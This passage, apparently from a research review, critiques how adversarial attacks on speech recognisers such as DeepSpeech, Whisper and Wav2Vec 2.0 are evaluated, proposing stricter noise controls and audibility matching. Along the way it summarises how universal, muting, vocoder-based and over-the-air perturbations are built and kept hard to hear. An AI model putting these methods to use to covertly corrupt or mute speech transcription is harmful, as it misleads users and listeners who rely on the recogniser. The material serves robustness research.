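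The algorithm starts with a silent perturbation and goes through the training recordings one at a time. If the perturbation already ruins a recording's transcript, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it looks for a small addition that will ruin it. To find one, it takes steps along the sign of the gradient to raise the CTC loss, with a penalty on the addition's energy. It then adds the result to the perturbation and clips every sample to the peak bound. It repeats passes over the training set until the success rate on a validation set reaches a target.

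An attack on a recording counts as a success if the character error rate (CER) is above 0.5, measured against DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording rather than what the speaker said. A perturbation of zero therefore has a success rate of 0%, and DeepSpeech's mistakes on clean speech do not count towards the attack. The threshold is high to address Carlini and Wagner's objection that a single misspelling, such as "sentense", should not count as a successful attack.

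For the baseline, Neekhara and colleagues replaced the universal perturbation with uniform random noise with the same peak bound. The table shows their results on the test recordings, with bounds in 16-bit units.

| Peak bound | Relative loudness (dB) | Mean CER, universal | Success, universal (%) | Success, uniform noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 | 0.64 | 56.1 | 5.4 |
| 150 | −38.3 | 0.82 | 72.5 | not tested |
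| 200 | −35.8 | 0.95 | 80.5 | 13.9 |
| 300 | −32.3 | 1.11 | 89.1 | 20 |
| 400 | −29.8 | 1.07 | 88.2 | 28 |

Success rates on the training recordings were at most three points higher, so the perturbation had not just adapted to those 5,000 files. Neekhara and colleagues conclude that noise in a random direction is much less likely to ruin a transcript than the universal perturbation with the same amount of distortion.

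The relative loudness adds little information beyond the bound, and none about the perturbation's energy. In every row it is 81.9 dB less than 20 log₁₀ of the bound, which shows only that the perturbation reaches its bound and that the recordings typically peak at about 12,400.

### Testing the comparison

The energies may therefore differ, by as much as 4.8 dB if the universal perturbation is saturated. In that case, noise would need a bound of 173 to match the energy of the perturbation at a bound of 100. Interpolating between the noise results gives a success rate of about 12% at 173, compared with 5.4% at 100, which would cut the perturbation's margin over noise from 51 to 45 points. For a perturbation bound of 200, the margin would fall from 67 to about 57 points.

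A comparison across rows needs no interpolation. Noise at a bound of 400 has at least 7.3 dB more energy than any perturbation at a bound of 100 can have, yet the noise succeeded on 28% of recordings and the universal perturbation at the lower bound succeeded on 56%. The mismatch in size at equal bounds somewhat exaggerates the perturbation's advantage over noise, but it can't explain that advantage.

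The paper reports the experiment less carefully than it should. The noise results appear only in a figure. One copy of the paper includes the underlying numbers in its text, and the last two look rounded. The text gives the universal perturbation a success rate of 65% at a bound of 100, while the table gives 56.1% on the test recordings and 57.5% on the training recordings. At a bound of 400, the figure shows 89.06% and the table 88.24%. The text also reports a success rate of 80.47% after training on only 1,000 recordings, but the same number appears in the main table, where the training set should have 5,000. None of these discrepancies undermines a margin of 45 points or more, but they would matter for a margin of five points.

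The success threshold is a bigger limitation. Noise that gave every recording a CER of 0.4 would have a success rate of 0%, although the transcripts would be badly damaged. Neekhara and colleagues give the mean CER for the universal perturbation but not for the noise, so readers can't tell how much damage the noise did below the threshold. They also can't calculate the excess error from these figures, because that requires the WER against the true text.

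The paper's evidence on transfer is even weaker. Neekhara and colleagues also applied the perturbations computed on DeepSpeech to a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different network design.

| Peak bound | Success on WaveNet (%) | Mean CER on WaveNet | Success on DeepSpeech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27.0 | 0.37 | 72.5 |
| 200 | 31.2 | 0.40 | 80.5 |
| 300 | 42.1 | 0.47 | 89.1 |
| 400 | 63.3 | 0.60 | 88.2 |

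They conclude that the attack transfers "to a significant extent", but they did not test random noise on the WaveNet recogniser. If WaveNet were as sensitive to noise as DeepSpeech, the attack would beat noise by 17 points at a bound of 200 and by 35 points at 400. If it were more sensitive, the margin could be much smaller. The attack's success rate on WaveNet doubled between bounds of 200 and 400, but so did the success rate of plain noise on DeepSpeech, from 14% to 28%. An attack that transfers weakly might produce the same trend, so the WaveNet results don't show whether the perturbation's design mattered there. Testing noise on WaveNet would have taken little compute, since it requires no gradients or optimisation.

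## Choosing the noise and adding stricter controls

White noise of the same size as the attack, like the uniform noise that Neekhara and colleagues used, shares no other properties with it. An optimised perturbation also has its own spectrum, varies in loudness over time, and is fitted to one recording sample by sample. Some of these properties could cause recognition errors even in noise made without the gradient. For example, noise in the frequency range of speech masks more of the speech than white noise of the same energy. Stricter controls therefore use noise that shares more of the attack's properties.

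| Control | Shared with the attack | Meaning of a high WER under the control |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Size | Any sound of that size does the damage |
| Noise with the attack's spectrum | Size and spectrum | Energy in sensitive frequencies is enough |
| Noise that also follows its loudness | Size, spectrum and loudness over time | The exact waveform hardly matters |
| Perturbation shifted in time | Waveform | The sound does damage wherever it falls |
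| Perturbation with its sign reversed | Everything but the direction | The damage does not depend on following the gradient |
| Perturbation made for another recording | Typical features of the attack's output | The attack is close to universal |
| Perturbation made for another objective | Optimiser and size | The choice of loss adds little |

No published attack on a speech recogniser seems to use noise matched in spectrum or loudness, or a sign-reversed perturbation, as a control. The other controls have near equivalents in the literature. All but the last need little computation, since they require only finished perturbations and some extra transcriptions.

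### Matching the spectrum and the loudness

Giving every frequency in the Fourier transform of the whole perturbation a random phase, then transforming back, produces noise with the attack's spectrum. This noise has the same energy as the attack at each frequency, but spread evenly over the recording. Matching the spectrum matters most when the perturbation occupies a narrow band. If the attack uses a quarter of the frequency range, white noise of equal total energy has only a quarter of its energy in that band, so it is 6 dB too quiet there. In the first-order model, if the gradient also lies in the band, restricting the noise to the band reduces the number of dimensions from d to d/4, so a typical draw changes the loss by twice as much, which corresponds to the same 6 dB.

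*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares a band-limited attack with random noise of equal energy. The attack reduced speech quality less than the noise did on three automatic measures. The paper attributes this to the attack avoiding high and low frequencies, an explanation that noise limited to the same band would have tested. The comparison also covers only sound quality, so it doesn't show how much the spectrum contributes to translation errors.

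Some evidence suggests that the spectrum matters for recognition too. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) trained a short universal sound that, when placed before speech, makes Whisper stop at once and return an empty transcript. They tested low-pass filters as a defence for the smallest English-only Whisper model. With a cut-off at 7.5 kHz, 99.5% of transcripts were still empty, but at 7 kHz only 35% were, so the attack seems to depend on a narrow band between the two. However, a 5 kHz cut-off, which removes that band and more, left 55% of transcripts empty, and most of the results come from single runs.

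A perturbation's loudness can vary as much as its spectrum. If an attack is confined to three seconds of a ten-second recording, noise with the same total energy spread over all ten seconds is about 5 dB too quiet during those three seconds. Attacks masked by the speech get louder and quieter with it, so steady noise matches them especially poorly.

One way to match spectrum and loudness together is to scramble the phase frame by frame. This means cutting the perturbation into short overlapping frames, computing each frame's spectrum, keeping the magnitudes, randomising the phases and putting the frames back together. Overlapping frames with random phases partly cancel, so the result needs rescaling to the original energy. *Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures* (2023) applies this method to whole utterances to test three detectors of fake speech.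 With phases shifted at random within a range of 1.5π, the detectors' error rates rose from 1–4% to 27–57%. Scrambling the speech itself distorts it severely, so the control should scramble only the perturbation and then add it to the untouched recording.

Phase scrambling might seem pointless for a recogniser like Whisper, which converts sound into a spectrogram without phase. But Whisper computes the spectrogram from the sum of speech and perturbation. If X and D are their complex values at one time and frequency, and φ is the angle between them, the energy there is

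$$|X+D|^2 = |X|^2 + |D|^2 + 2\,|X|\,|D|\cos\varphi$$

When the perturbation is 20 dB below the speech, its power is 1% of the speech power, but the cross term in the power of their sum can reach 20%. An attacker can choose the sign of the cross term at every point. After the perturbation is scrambled, the cross term is as likely to be negative as positive, and only the perturbation's own small power still contributes reliably.

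### Shifting, swapping and reversing the perturbation

Shifting the perturbation in time preserves its waveform but changes its alignment with the speech. Short and long shifts test different things. A shift of half a millisecond reverses the sign of a 1 kHz component relative to the speech but leaves the perturbation on the same speech sound, while a shift of a second or more moves it to other words. It is best to wrap the end of the perturbation round to the start, so that no energy is lost, and to average over several shifts.

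In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) came close to running this control. They wanted to jam recognisers during live conversation, where speech has already passed by the time an attack on it is ready. As one comparison, they computed a PGD perturbation on earlier speech and applied it to what the speaker said next. That perturbation was both shifted and made for different words by the same speaker. The peak of every perturbation below was limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak.

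| WER (%) | DeepSpeech | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Uniform noise | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| PGD computed on earlier speech | 20.5 | 44.4 |
| PGD computed on the same speech | 100.9 | 94.5 |

On DeepSpeech, the misaligned perturbation kept only about 9% of the attack's margin over noise. Energy may account for part of that 9%, since uniform noise can be up to 4.8 dB quieter than a perturbation with the same peak. On Wav2Vec 2.0, the misaligned perturbation kept about 45%. Energy can't explain this, because noise with a peak 16 dB higher gave a WER of only 22.0%. Nearly half of the attack's advantage on that model therefore seems to come from a perturbation that also disrupts recognition of speech it was not made for. The white-noise baseline alone would have made the two models look similar.

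Shifting the perturbation is a weak control for attacks trained to work even when shifted. Chiquier and colleagues also trained a network to predict perturbations for upcoming speech. Under the same peak limit, these perturbations raised DeepSpeech's WER to 80.2%.

Swapping perturbations between recordings by different speakers, and rescaling each one to the original SNR, tests more thoroughly whether an attack depends on the recording. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, found that attacks on models that remove background noise from speech worked best when made for a single utterance, and they could not make a universal perturbation that was also imperceptible. A swapped perturbation would probably do little harm to those models, but the Wav2Vec 2.0 result is a reason not to assume the same of recognisers.

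Reversing the sign is the closest match of all. The perturbation −δ has the same peak, energy, spectrum and timing as δ, and on its own it sounds the same. To first order, it should lower the loss by as much as the attack raises it. The curvature term ½δᵀHδ, by contrast, is the same for both signs. With the loss measured on the clean recording and under each sign, the rise under attack therefore splits into two parts:

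$$\text{sign-dependent} = \frac{L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)}{2}$$

$$\text{sign-independent} = \frac{L(x+\delta)+L(x-\delta)}{2}-L(x)$$

Suppose the loss is 10 on the clean recording, 110 under the attack and 30 when the perturbation's sign is reversed. Of the 100-point rise, 40 points depend on the sign and 60 do not. The 60 points could come from masking or from curvature along this direction, and the phase-scrambled control helps to tell these apart. The split works only for the loss, because the WER of a recording transcribed without errors can't fall when the loss does.

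### How many noise draws to allow

Attacks often keep the best of many attempts, while the noise baseline usually uses a single draw. An attack that uses a thousand queries should therefore be compared with the best of a thousand noise draws. The table extends the first-order estimate for a thousand draws to other numbers of draws, and gives the gain in decibels over a draw one standard deviation above average. For ten seconds of sound, the attack's advantage starts at 52 dB.

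| Noise draws | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain (dB) | Remaining advantage (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 8 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 12 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14 | 38 |

Random search gains about 10 dB with a thousand draws and less than 4 dB more with a million. To raise the loss half as much as the attack does, it would need roughly 10^10,000 draws.

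The number of draws is therefore not critical. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* uses 100 iterations for PGD, 2,000 for a genetic algorithm and 5,000 for the method of Carlini and Wagner. Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 5,000 gains the noise about 3 dB. Iterations are not the same as queries, since a genetic algorithm tests many candidates in each iteration and a gradient step needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Computing time is a reasonable alternative to counting iterations. Schwarzer and colleagues gave each of their attacks about an hour on the same type of graphics card, which allowed 5,000 to 20,000 iterations depending on the model.

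The gain in loss is ten decibels, but the gain in success rate can be much larger. Suppose one noise draw succeeds on 5.4% of recordings, the figure for the quietest noise in the DeepSpeech experiment of Neekhara and colleagues. If each new draw has a 5.4% chance of succeeding on any recording, 50 draws will succeed at least once on 94% of recordings. If the draws always succeed on the same few recordings, the figure stays at 5.4%. Testing a single draw can't distinguish these cases, so a query attack with a 90% success rate may or may not be better than repeated random draws.

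The results should list the average over noise draws and the best of many draws in separate rows. The average is the right figure for the excess error because it describes unselected noise, and a handful of draws per recording is usually enough to estimate it. The best draw is a control for selection, so it should be chosen using the same feedback as the attack. If the attacker sees only transcripts, the noise should not be chosen using the recognizer's loss. For a universal attack, the best draw should be chosen on the training recordings and then tested on new ones. Testing a thousand draws on each of 100 ten-second recordings means transcribing about 278 hours of audio, so it may be necessary to use a random subset of the test set.

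### *SoundBreak*: different objectives at similar distortion

An attack can also be compared with a perturbation made by the same optimiser for a different objective. *SoundBreak* has the most useful data for this. Its perturbations are ten-second sounds trained to mislead VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. By default, training starts from a recording of ringing bells and produces one sound that is used for every input. The paper also tests the perturbations on Whisper Large-v2 with LibriSpeech recordings.

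| Objective | SI-SNR (dB) | Energy relative to speech | Rise in Whisper's WER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | −11.5 | 14 | 97.2 |
| All six objectives combined | −6.2 | 4.2 | 49.1 |
| Change the audio encoder's output | −1.8 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| Reduce attention to the video | −1.0 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Randomise attention | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
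| Change the internal states | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Negative values of SI-SNR, the scale-invariant SNR, are unusual for attacks that claim low distortion, so the calculation deserves a check. With the average removed from both signals, the paper's formula amounts to

$$\text{SI-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{(1+a)^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|\delta_\perp\|^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\langle \delta, x\rangle}{\|x\|^2}$$

where δ⊥ is the part of the perturbation that is not a scaled copy of the speech. A sound shared by all recordings should have almost no correlation with any one of them, so a is close to zero and the result is practically the ordinary SNR. The paper also rescales the mixture to its peak, but this has no effect on a scale-invariant measure. The negative values can therefore be taken at face value, and the perturbations in the first four rows have more energy than the speech.

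According to the abstract, attacks can succeed with an SI-SNR above 0 dB. Against VideoLLAMA2, the most effective of the three objectives in that range changed 56% of the correct answers. The attacks that changed 89% and 96% had SI-SNRs of −1.8 and −6.2 dB, respectively. None of the three objectives above 0 dB raised Whisper's WER by more than 6.2 points.

*SoundBreak* doesn't specify which recordings it used to measure SI-SNR. If it used the soundtracks of the videos, the values for LibriSpeech could be quite different. But since the perturbations are fixed, all the values should shift by about the same number of decibels, and the differences between objectives should remain.

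Those differences contradict the paper's conclusion that recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion, and show that the attack's objective also mattered. The encoder and video-attention attacks had different effects although they were nearly the same size, and the combined attack did half as much damage as the encoder attack despite being 4.5 dB louder.

It is less clear that the encoder attack found a weakness specific to recognisers. VideoLLAMA2's audio encoder is not Whisper's, and the attack may have turned the bells into a sound that masks speech better. In an earlier experiment, white noise as loud as the speech raised the WER of Whisper-small, a smaller model, to 52%, so masking could explain a good part of the 96 points. A phase-scrambled copy of each perturbation would test this. The paper also lacks the obvious first controls, which are the unmodified bells and plain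 noise at the same level.

Objectives can also differ in how well the optimiser has solved them. When *SoundBreak* raised the number of training steps from 200,000 to 400,000 on the same amount of data, the success rate of the correct-answer objective on VideoLLAMA2 rose from 1.9% to 73.6%. The paper also found that success rates were sensitive to the random starting point. A comparison of objectives therefore needs several runs of each, with enough steps to converge, so that a control doesn't appear weak just because its optimisation stopped too early.

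### Attacks that do more than add sound to speech

Added noise is the wrong control for some attacks. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) studies attacks that delete parts of the speech spectrum, and adding noise is a defence against these attacks. On one set of recordings, the right amount of noise removed between 43% and 73% of the errors, although too much noise was itself harmful. A suitable control would delete other, randomly chosen components with the same total energy.

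The sound in Wong and Shen's attack comes before the speech, so it can't mask a word. They rightly put their random noise in the same place. The noise never produced an empty transcript on either of two small Whisper models, even at full scale, while the trained sound muted 98% to 100% of recordings at a peak bound of 0.005. But random noise is unlikely to trigger the model's signal to stop, so this control is easy to beat. They also trained a sound with a looser objective, which rewarded stopping within the first few words. At the same bound, this second sound muted 96% of recordings on the smaller model but only 4% on the larger one, where the optimisation had not converged.

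The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole waveform. A speech model, WavLM, turns the recording into a sequence of features, and an optimiser changes these features by up to 10% of their total norm. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, then produces the new waveform. After 50 optimisation steps against Whisper-small, the word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%.

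The vocoder's output would differ from the original waveform even if the features were unchanged, so the difference between the two waveforms is a poor measure of the attack's size. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had this problem with sound rebuilt from spectrograms. Before any attack, the rebuilt sound had an SNR above 90 dB if the method kept the phase, but below 20 dB if it had to estimate the phase. The paper warns that this noise also masks the perturbation, so it measures the attack against sound rebuilt from the unperturbed spectrogram.

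The same reference point works for the vocoder attack. Writing E for the feature extractor, V for the vocoder and r for a random change, the comparison needs three rows:

$$V(E(x)), \qquad V(E(x)+r), \qquad V(E(x)+\delta)$$

The first control measures the errors from resynthesis alone, and the second adds a random change r with the same norm as the attack's change δ. Independent random values in every frame would make the features change abruptly between frames, which the attack's loss discourages, so r should also vary about as smoothly over time as δ.

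Liao and colleagues report neither control directly. The nearest is a run without the attack loss, which optimised only for smooth sound without high-frequency artefacts. Its WER was 6.6%, so the vocoder probably causes little of the damage on Whisper-small. But that run may not have used the full 10% budget, so it doesn't show what a random change of that size would do. The missing controls matter more for HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, where the attack reached WERs of 39.8% and 42.1%, because either model could be more sensitive to resynthesised speech than Whisper-small is.

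Liao and colleagues argue that matching norms exactly is not meaningful across additive noise, sounds placed before the speech, and vocoder attacks. This is a fair objection to comparing those attacks with one another, but it doesn't rule out the random control, which uses the same features and norm as the attack.

### Attacks played through the air

When an attack reaches the recogniser through a loudspeaker and a microphone, the equipment and the room also cause errors. Chiquier and colleagues did not model room acoustics in training because strong reverberation makes recognisers fail even without an attack. A test through the air therefore needs clean speech, speech with noise and speech with the attack, all played over the same loudspeaker in the same room at a fixed volume. If a person speaks live while a loudspeaker plays only the attack, the control should have the loudspeaker play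 only the noise.

In their simulations, Schwarzer and colleagues pass the speech, the background noise and the perturbation through the same room response. A random-noise control should go through it as well.

Noise that matches the attack's energy in the sound file may not match it at the microphone. A small loudspeaker reproduces low frequencies weakly, so it may weaken white noise and a band-limited attack by different amounts. An experimenter can match them by playing each one alone, recording it where the recogniser's microphone will be, subtracting the background energy and adjusting the noise until the levels agree.

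Liao and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They played 100 utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. Clean speech had a WER of 7.45% and attacked speech had 78.23%, so playback alone can't explain the result. They did not replay the vocoder's unperturbed output or random feature changes. These controls matter here because a loudspeaker could make slight vocoder artefacts worse.

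*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) reports neither replayed clean speech nor replayed noise. Because the attack is targeted, a noise control isn't needed to rule out the chosen sentence appearing by chance. Replaying clean speech would still show how many of the remaining errors come from the room. The paper's most informative controls are versions of the attack with one training step left out, all played ten times through the same portable speaker and recorded with the same laptop microphone. The full attack, trained with over 700 simulated rooms, had a WER of 9% against the attacker's sentence. The WER rose to 87% without the simulated rooms and to 24% without random time shifts during training, so alignment matters over the air too. Ten replays of one sound measure how much playback varies, but not how well the attack would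 work on other recordings.

Replays also complicate the best-of-many control, because the same noise can give a different transcript each time it is played. Choosing the draw with the highest WER partly selects for a replay that happened to produce a high WER. Researchers should replay both the chosen draw and the chosen attack, and count only the new recordings.

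## Matching what listeners hear

An attack's budget is meant to keep listeners from noticing the perturbation. The controls so far fix its size in samples or decibels, which are easy to compute but only loosely related to what people hear. If an attack is hard to hear at an SNR of 20 dB and white noise is obvious at the same SNR, the two match in energy but not in audibility, which the budget was meant to limit. Comparing them at equal audibility requires finding the levels at which listeners notice them equally.

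### Why equal SNR is not equal audibility

Speech can mask noise, but mainly at nearby frequencies. A vowel with a strong component at 500 Hz can hide noise around 500 Hz but does little to hide noise at 5 kHz. The SNR is computed from the total energy over all frequencies and the whole recording, so noise of a given energy produces the same SNR whether or not the speech masks it.

White noise is poorly hidden in both frequency and time. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, half of its energy lies above 4 kHz, where speech usually has little. Suppose that 1% of the speech energy is up there. With an overall SNR of 30 dB, the SNR above 4 kHz is then

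$$30 + 10\log_{10}\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 13\ \text{dB}$$

Below 4 kHz, it is 33 dB. In the pauses, there is no speech to mask the noise. If the recording's background is 50 dB below the speech, noise 30 dB below the speech is 20 dB louder than that background, and the listener hears a hiss between the words.

An attack can avoid both problems by putting its energy where the speech is loud. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* did this with the hearing thresholds used in MP3 compression, which estimate how loud a sound can be at each time and frequency before it becomes audible. A parameter sets how far, in decibels, the attack may exceed these thresholds. The last column below gives the paper's measure of perceptible noise, the average excess over all times and frequencies.

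| Permitted excess | SNR (dB) | Perceptible noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| 40 dB | 17.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 dB | 21.8 | 5.5 |
| 0 dB | 19.4 | 3.1 |

From the second-to-last row to the last, the perturbation gets 2.4 dB louder by SNR, but less of it exceeds the thresholds. The two measures may disagree partly because the SNRs cover only successful attacks, while the last column covers all the speech recordings.

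### White noise and recorded noise at the same SNR

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of recognisers under many kinds of distortion, provides a larger comparison. It estimates how much each distortion degrades speech using two automatic quality measures, PESQ and DNSMOS, and rescales the results to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher values meaning worse quality. The table compares white noise with ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 recorded environmental sounds.

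| Normalised degradation | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, DNSMOS | 70.3 | 87.5 | 101.6 | 117.3 |
| ESC-50, DNSMOS | 37.7 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 71.3 |
| White noise, PESQ | 42.2 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| ESC-50, PESQ | 20.3 | 43.2 | 65.9 | 79.7 |

At 30 dB, white noise has roughly twice the degradation score of the environmental sounds in ESC-50 on both PESQ and DNSMOS. However, the level at which the two noises match in quality depends heavily on the measure. By PESQ, white noise at 30 dB is about as bad as ESC-50 noise at 20 dB. By DNSMOS, it is about as bad as ESC-50 noise at 0 dB.

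The SNRs are also in some doubt, because the column headings above follow the benchmark's table of settings, but its main text lists environmental noise levels of 10 to 40 dB. If the main text is right, the ESC-50 rows start at 40 dB, and the difference shrinks to 20 dB by DNSMOS and disappears by PESQ. Recorded noise is not always milder. One row, labelled only as environmental noise, has scores of 51.8 and 39.7 at the lowest severity, so on PESQ it is nearly as bad as white noise.

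The same table includes a universal attack with low scores of 11.7 and 8.8. These scores are not evidence that the attack is less audible than white noise of the same size, because the attack's lowest severity is set at 40 dB and there is no white noise at that level for comparison.

### How the automatic measures work

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), which dates from 2001 and was built to test telephone networks and codecs, compares a degraded recording with the clean original. It brings both to the same level, aligns them in time and estimates the loudness of each at every time and frequency. It then ignores differences too small to hear, weights added sound more heavily than missing sound, and combines the rest into a score that predicts the average rating from a panel of listeners. The original version covers only the telephone band, up to about 3.4 kHz, so it leaves out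 the higher frequencies where white noise stands out most. Experimenters need the wideband version for 16 kHz audio.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how many words a listener will understand, and was developed for noisy and noise-reduced speech. It splits the clean and degraded recordings into 15 frequency bands, tracks how the energy in each band changes over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, and averages the correlations between the two recordings. A score of 1 means that the energy patterns are identical. STOI discards frames more than 40 dB below the loudest one and ignores frequencies above about 4.3 kHz. A recording with an obvious hiss in every pause can therefore score close to 1, which makes STOI a poor choice for matching audibility.

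DNSMOS is a neural network trained on listeners' ratings to rank noise-suppression systems. It scores a recording without comparing it to the original, so it can't separate the perturbation from noise that was already there. The change in score between the original and the attacked recording is therefore more useful than the score alone.

Masking thresholds are a model of hearing rather than a quality score. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed them as follows. They cut the speech into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and calculated the power at each frequency. The maskers are the peaks in this spectrum that are audible in silence and stronger than anything else close by. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency, by an amount that falls off on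 either side. Adding these contributions to the threshold in silence gives the overall threshold θ(k) at frequency k. If p(k) is the perturbation's power on the same decibel scale, the attack's penalty for each window is

$$\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor}\max\{p(k)-\theta(k),\,0\}$$

where N is the window length. The penalty only counts power above the threshold, so the attack can add as much as it likes underneath. As an average, however, it can be small even if the perturbation is well above the threshold at a few frequencies. Long windows are another weakness. If a word starts near the end of a window, the model treats it as masking noise from the whole 128 milliseconds, including noise that the listener hears before the word begins.

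Two papers use cruder substitutes. *Dompteur* uses the segmental SNR, which averages the SNRs of short frames and so accounts for noise in the pauses. *SoundBreak* compares spectrograms of the clean and attacked sound using LPIPS, a measure built to predict how similar two images look to people. LPIPS contains no model of hearing, so its values need checking against listeners' judgments before being used to match levels.

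### Whether the measures work on optimised perturbations

All of these measures were developed on ordinary distortions, such as codec artefacts and background noise. They can be accurate on those and may still rank an optimised perturbation incorrectly against random noise. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) states that it is unknown how PESQ and similar metrics relate to human hearing of adversarial audio.

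Neural quality measures can also be attacked. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) computed small perturbations that shifted the scores of a network that rates speech, background and overall quality without a clean original for comparison. Retraining the network on attacked audio cut the shift to less than half. These perturbations targeted the quality network, so an attack on a recogniser will not necessarily shift the quality scores. However, an attacker who used the score as a penalty could well end up exploiting such errors.

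The direct way to validate a measure is to collect listeners' ratings of attacked audio and see how well the measure predicts them. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) did this for attacks on speaker-identification systems, comparing ratings with the SNR, two norms and several quality measures. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) ran a larger test, in which listeners rated 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed ten-second clips, covering six types of perturbation, and made 45,000 choices between two perturbed versions of the same clip. The paper concludes that existing measures match these judgements too poorly and trains a new one. The clips were music, so a measure that did well on them would still need testing on speech, which has more pauses.

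Masking thresholds have the best support on speech, because two studies had listeners compare attacks made with and without them and found that the thresholds make an attack harder to hear. But matching assumes that an attack and a random noise are equally audible when they exceed the threshold by the same amount, and neither study shows this.

### What listeners were asked

Some papers support claims of stealth with tests that measured only whether people could still understand the speech. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava had 23 people label 1,500 attacked recordings of single words. The listeners gave the original word for 89% of the clips, the attacker's word for 0.6% and another word for 9.4%. The paper reports no labels for clean clips, so it is unclear whether the noise caused the 9.4%. *SirenAttack* (2019) included clean clips from the same collection,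 and its listeners got 93.5% of them right, compared with 92.0% of the attacked ones. Unclear recordings could therefore explain most of the errors in the 2018 test.

About half of the listeners in *SirenAttack* noticed noise in the attacked clips, although the paper calls the attack stealthy. The words were almost as easy to recognise as in the original clips, but 38.5% of participants found the attacked clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

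The psychoacoustic hiding study found the same contrast under better conditions, with headphones in a soundproof room. In the first part, 22 listeners transcribed original and attacked sentences. Their WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the attacked ones, so the attack made almost no difference to understanding. When they heard the perturbation alone, none of them recognised any speech in it.

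In the second part, 30 listeners took a MUSHRA test, a standard format in which people rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against the original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, the anchor, to check listeners' attention. Three listeners failed the check. The others almost always gave the hidden original 100 and usually rated the attacked versions lower, so they could hear the perturbations that had no effect on their transcripts. The anchor was an attack made without hearing thresholds and got significantly lower ratings than the attacks made with them. Because this anchor is specific to the study, the study's scores cannot be compared with those of other MUSHRA tests.

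The most useful data for matching come from Qin and colleagues, who asked three questions of increasing difficulty. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who got obvious questions wrong. Each person did one experiment with 20 comparisons, wearing headphones and replaying clips as often as they liked. The study tested the masked attack described above and Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, which does not account for masking.

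| Answers (%) | Clean | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Original picked as more natural than the attack | – | 66 | 82 |
| "Identical to the original" | 85 | 76 | 24 |

On the first question, the masked attack was not significantly different from clean speech, but the test was fairly small. If the participants and clips were split evenly, each percentage in that row is based on about 170 answers, and a true difference of ten points would be compatible with the result. On the second question, listeners could tell the masked attack from the original more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The title's "imperceptible" therefore applies to someone who hears the attacked clip alone, as a victim usually would.

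Percentages from different questions can be put on a common scale with the sensitivity index d′, from signal detection theory. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a proportion p below it, then

$$d'_{\text{single}} = z(\text{attacked clips called noisy}) - z(\text{clean clips called noisy})$$

$$d'_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{originals picked correctly})$$

A value of 0 means that listeners can't tell the two apart. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, both formulas give 1.29. For the masked attack, they give 0.14 for single clips and 0.58 for pairs. These figures are approximate because the pooled answers are treated as one listener's, but they show how much the question listeners are asked matters when the perturbation is faint. A pair test is better for matching because it detects perturbations that a single-clip test misses.

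Listeners' answers also depend on which other clips they hear. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiments with louder attacks designed to work despite simulated room echo. Listeners called clean clips noisy only 6% of the time, down from 19% before, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the contrast with obviously noisy clips. Listeners called the attacks noisy 100% of the time. Adding the masking penalty reduced this only to 83% and lowered the attacks' success rate from 63% to 50%. Because the rate for clean clips can drop by two thirds between sessions, listeners have to judge the attack and the noise baseline in the same session.

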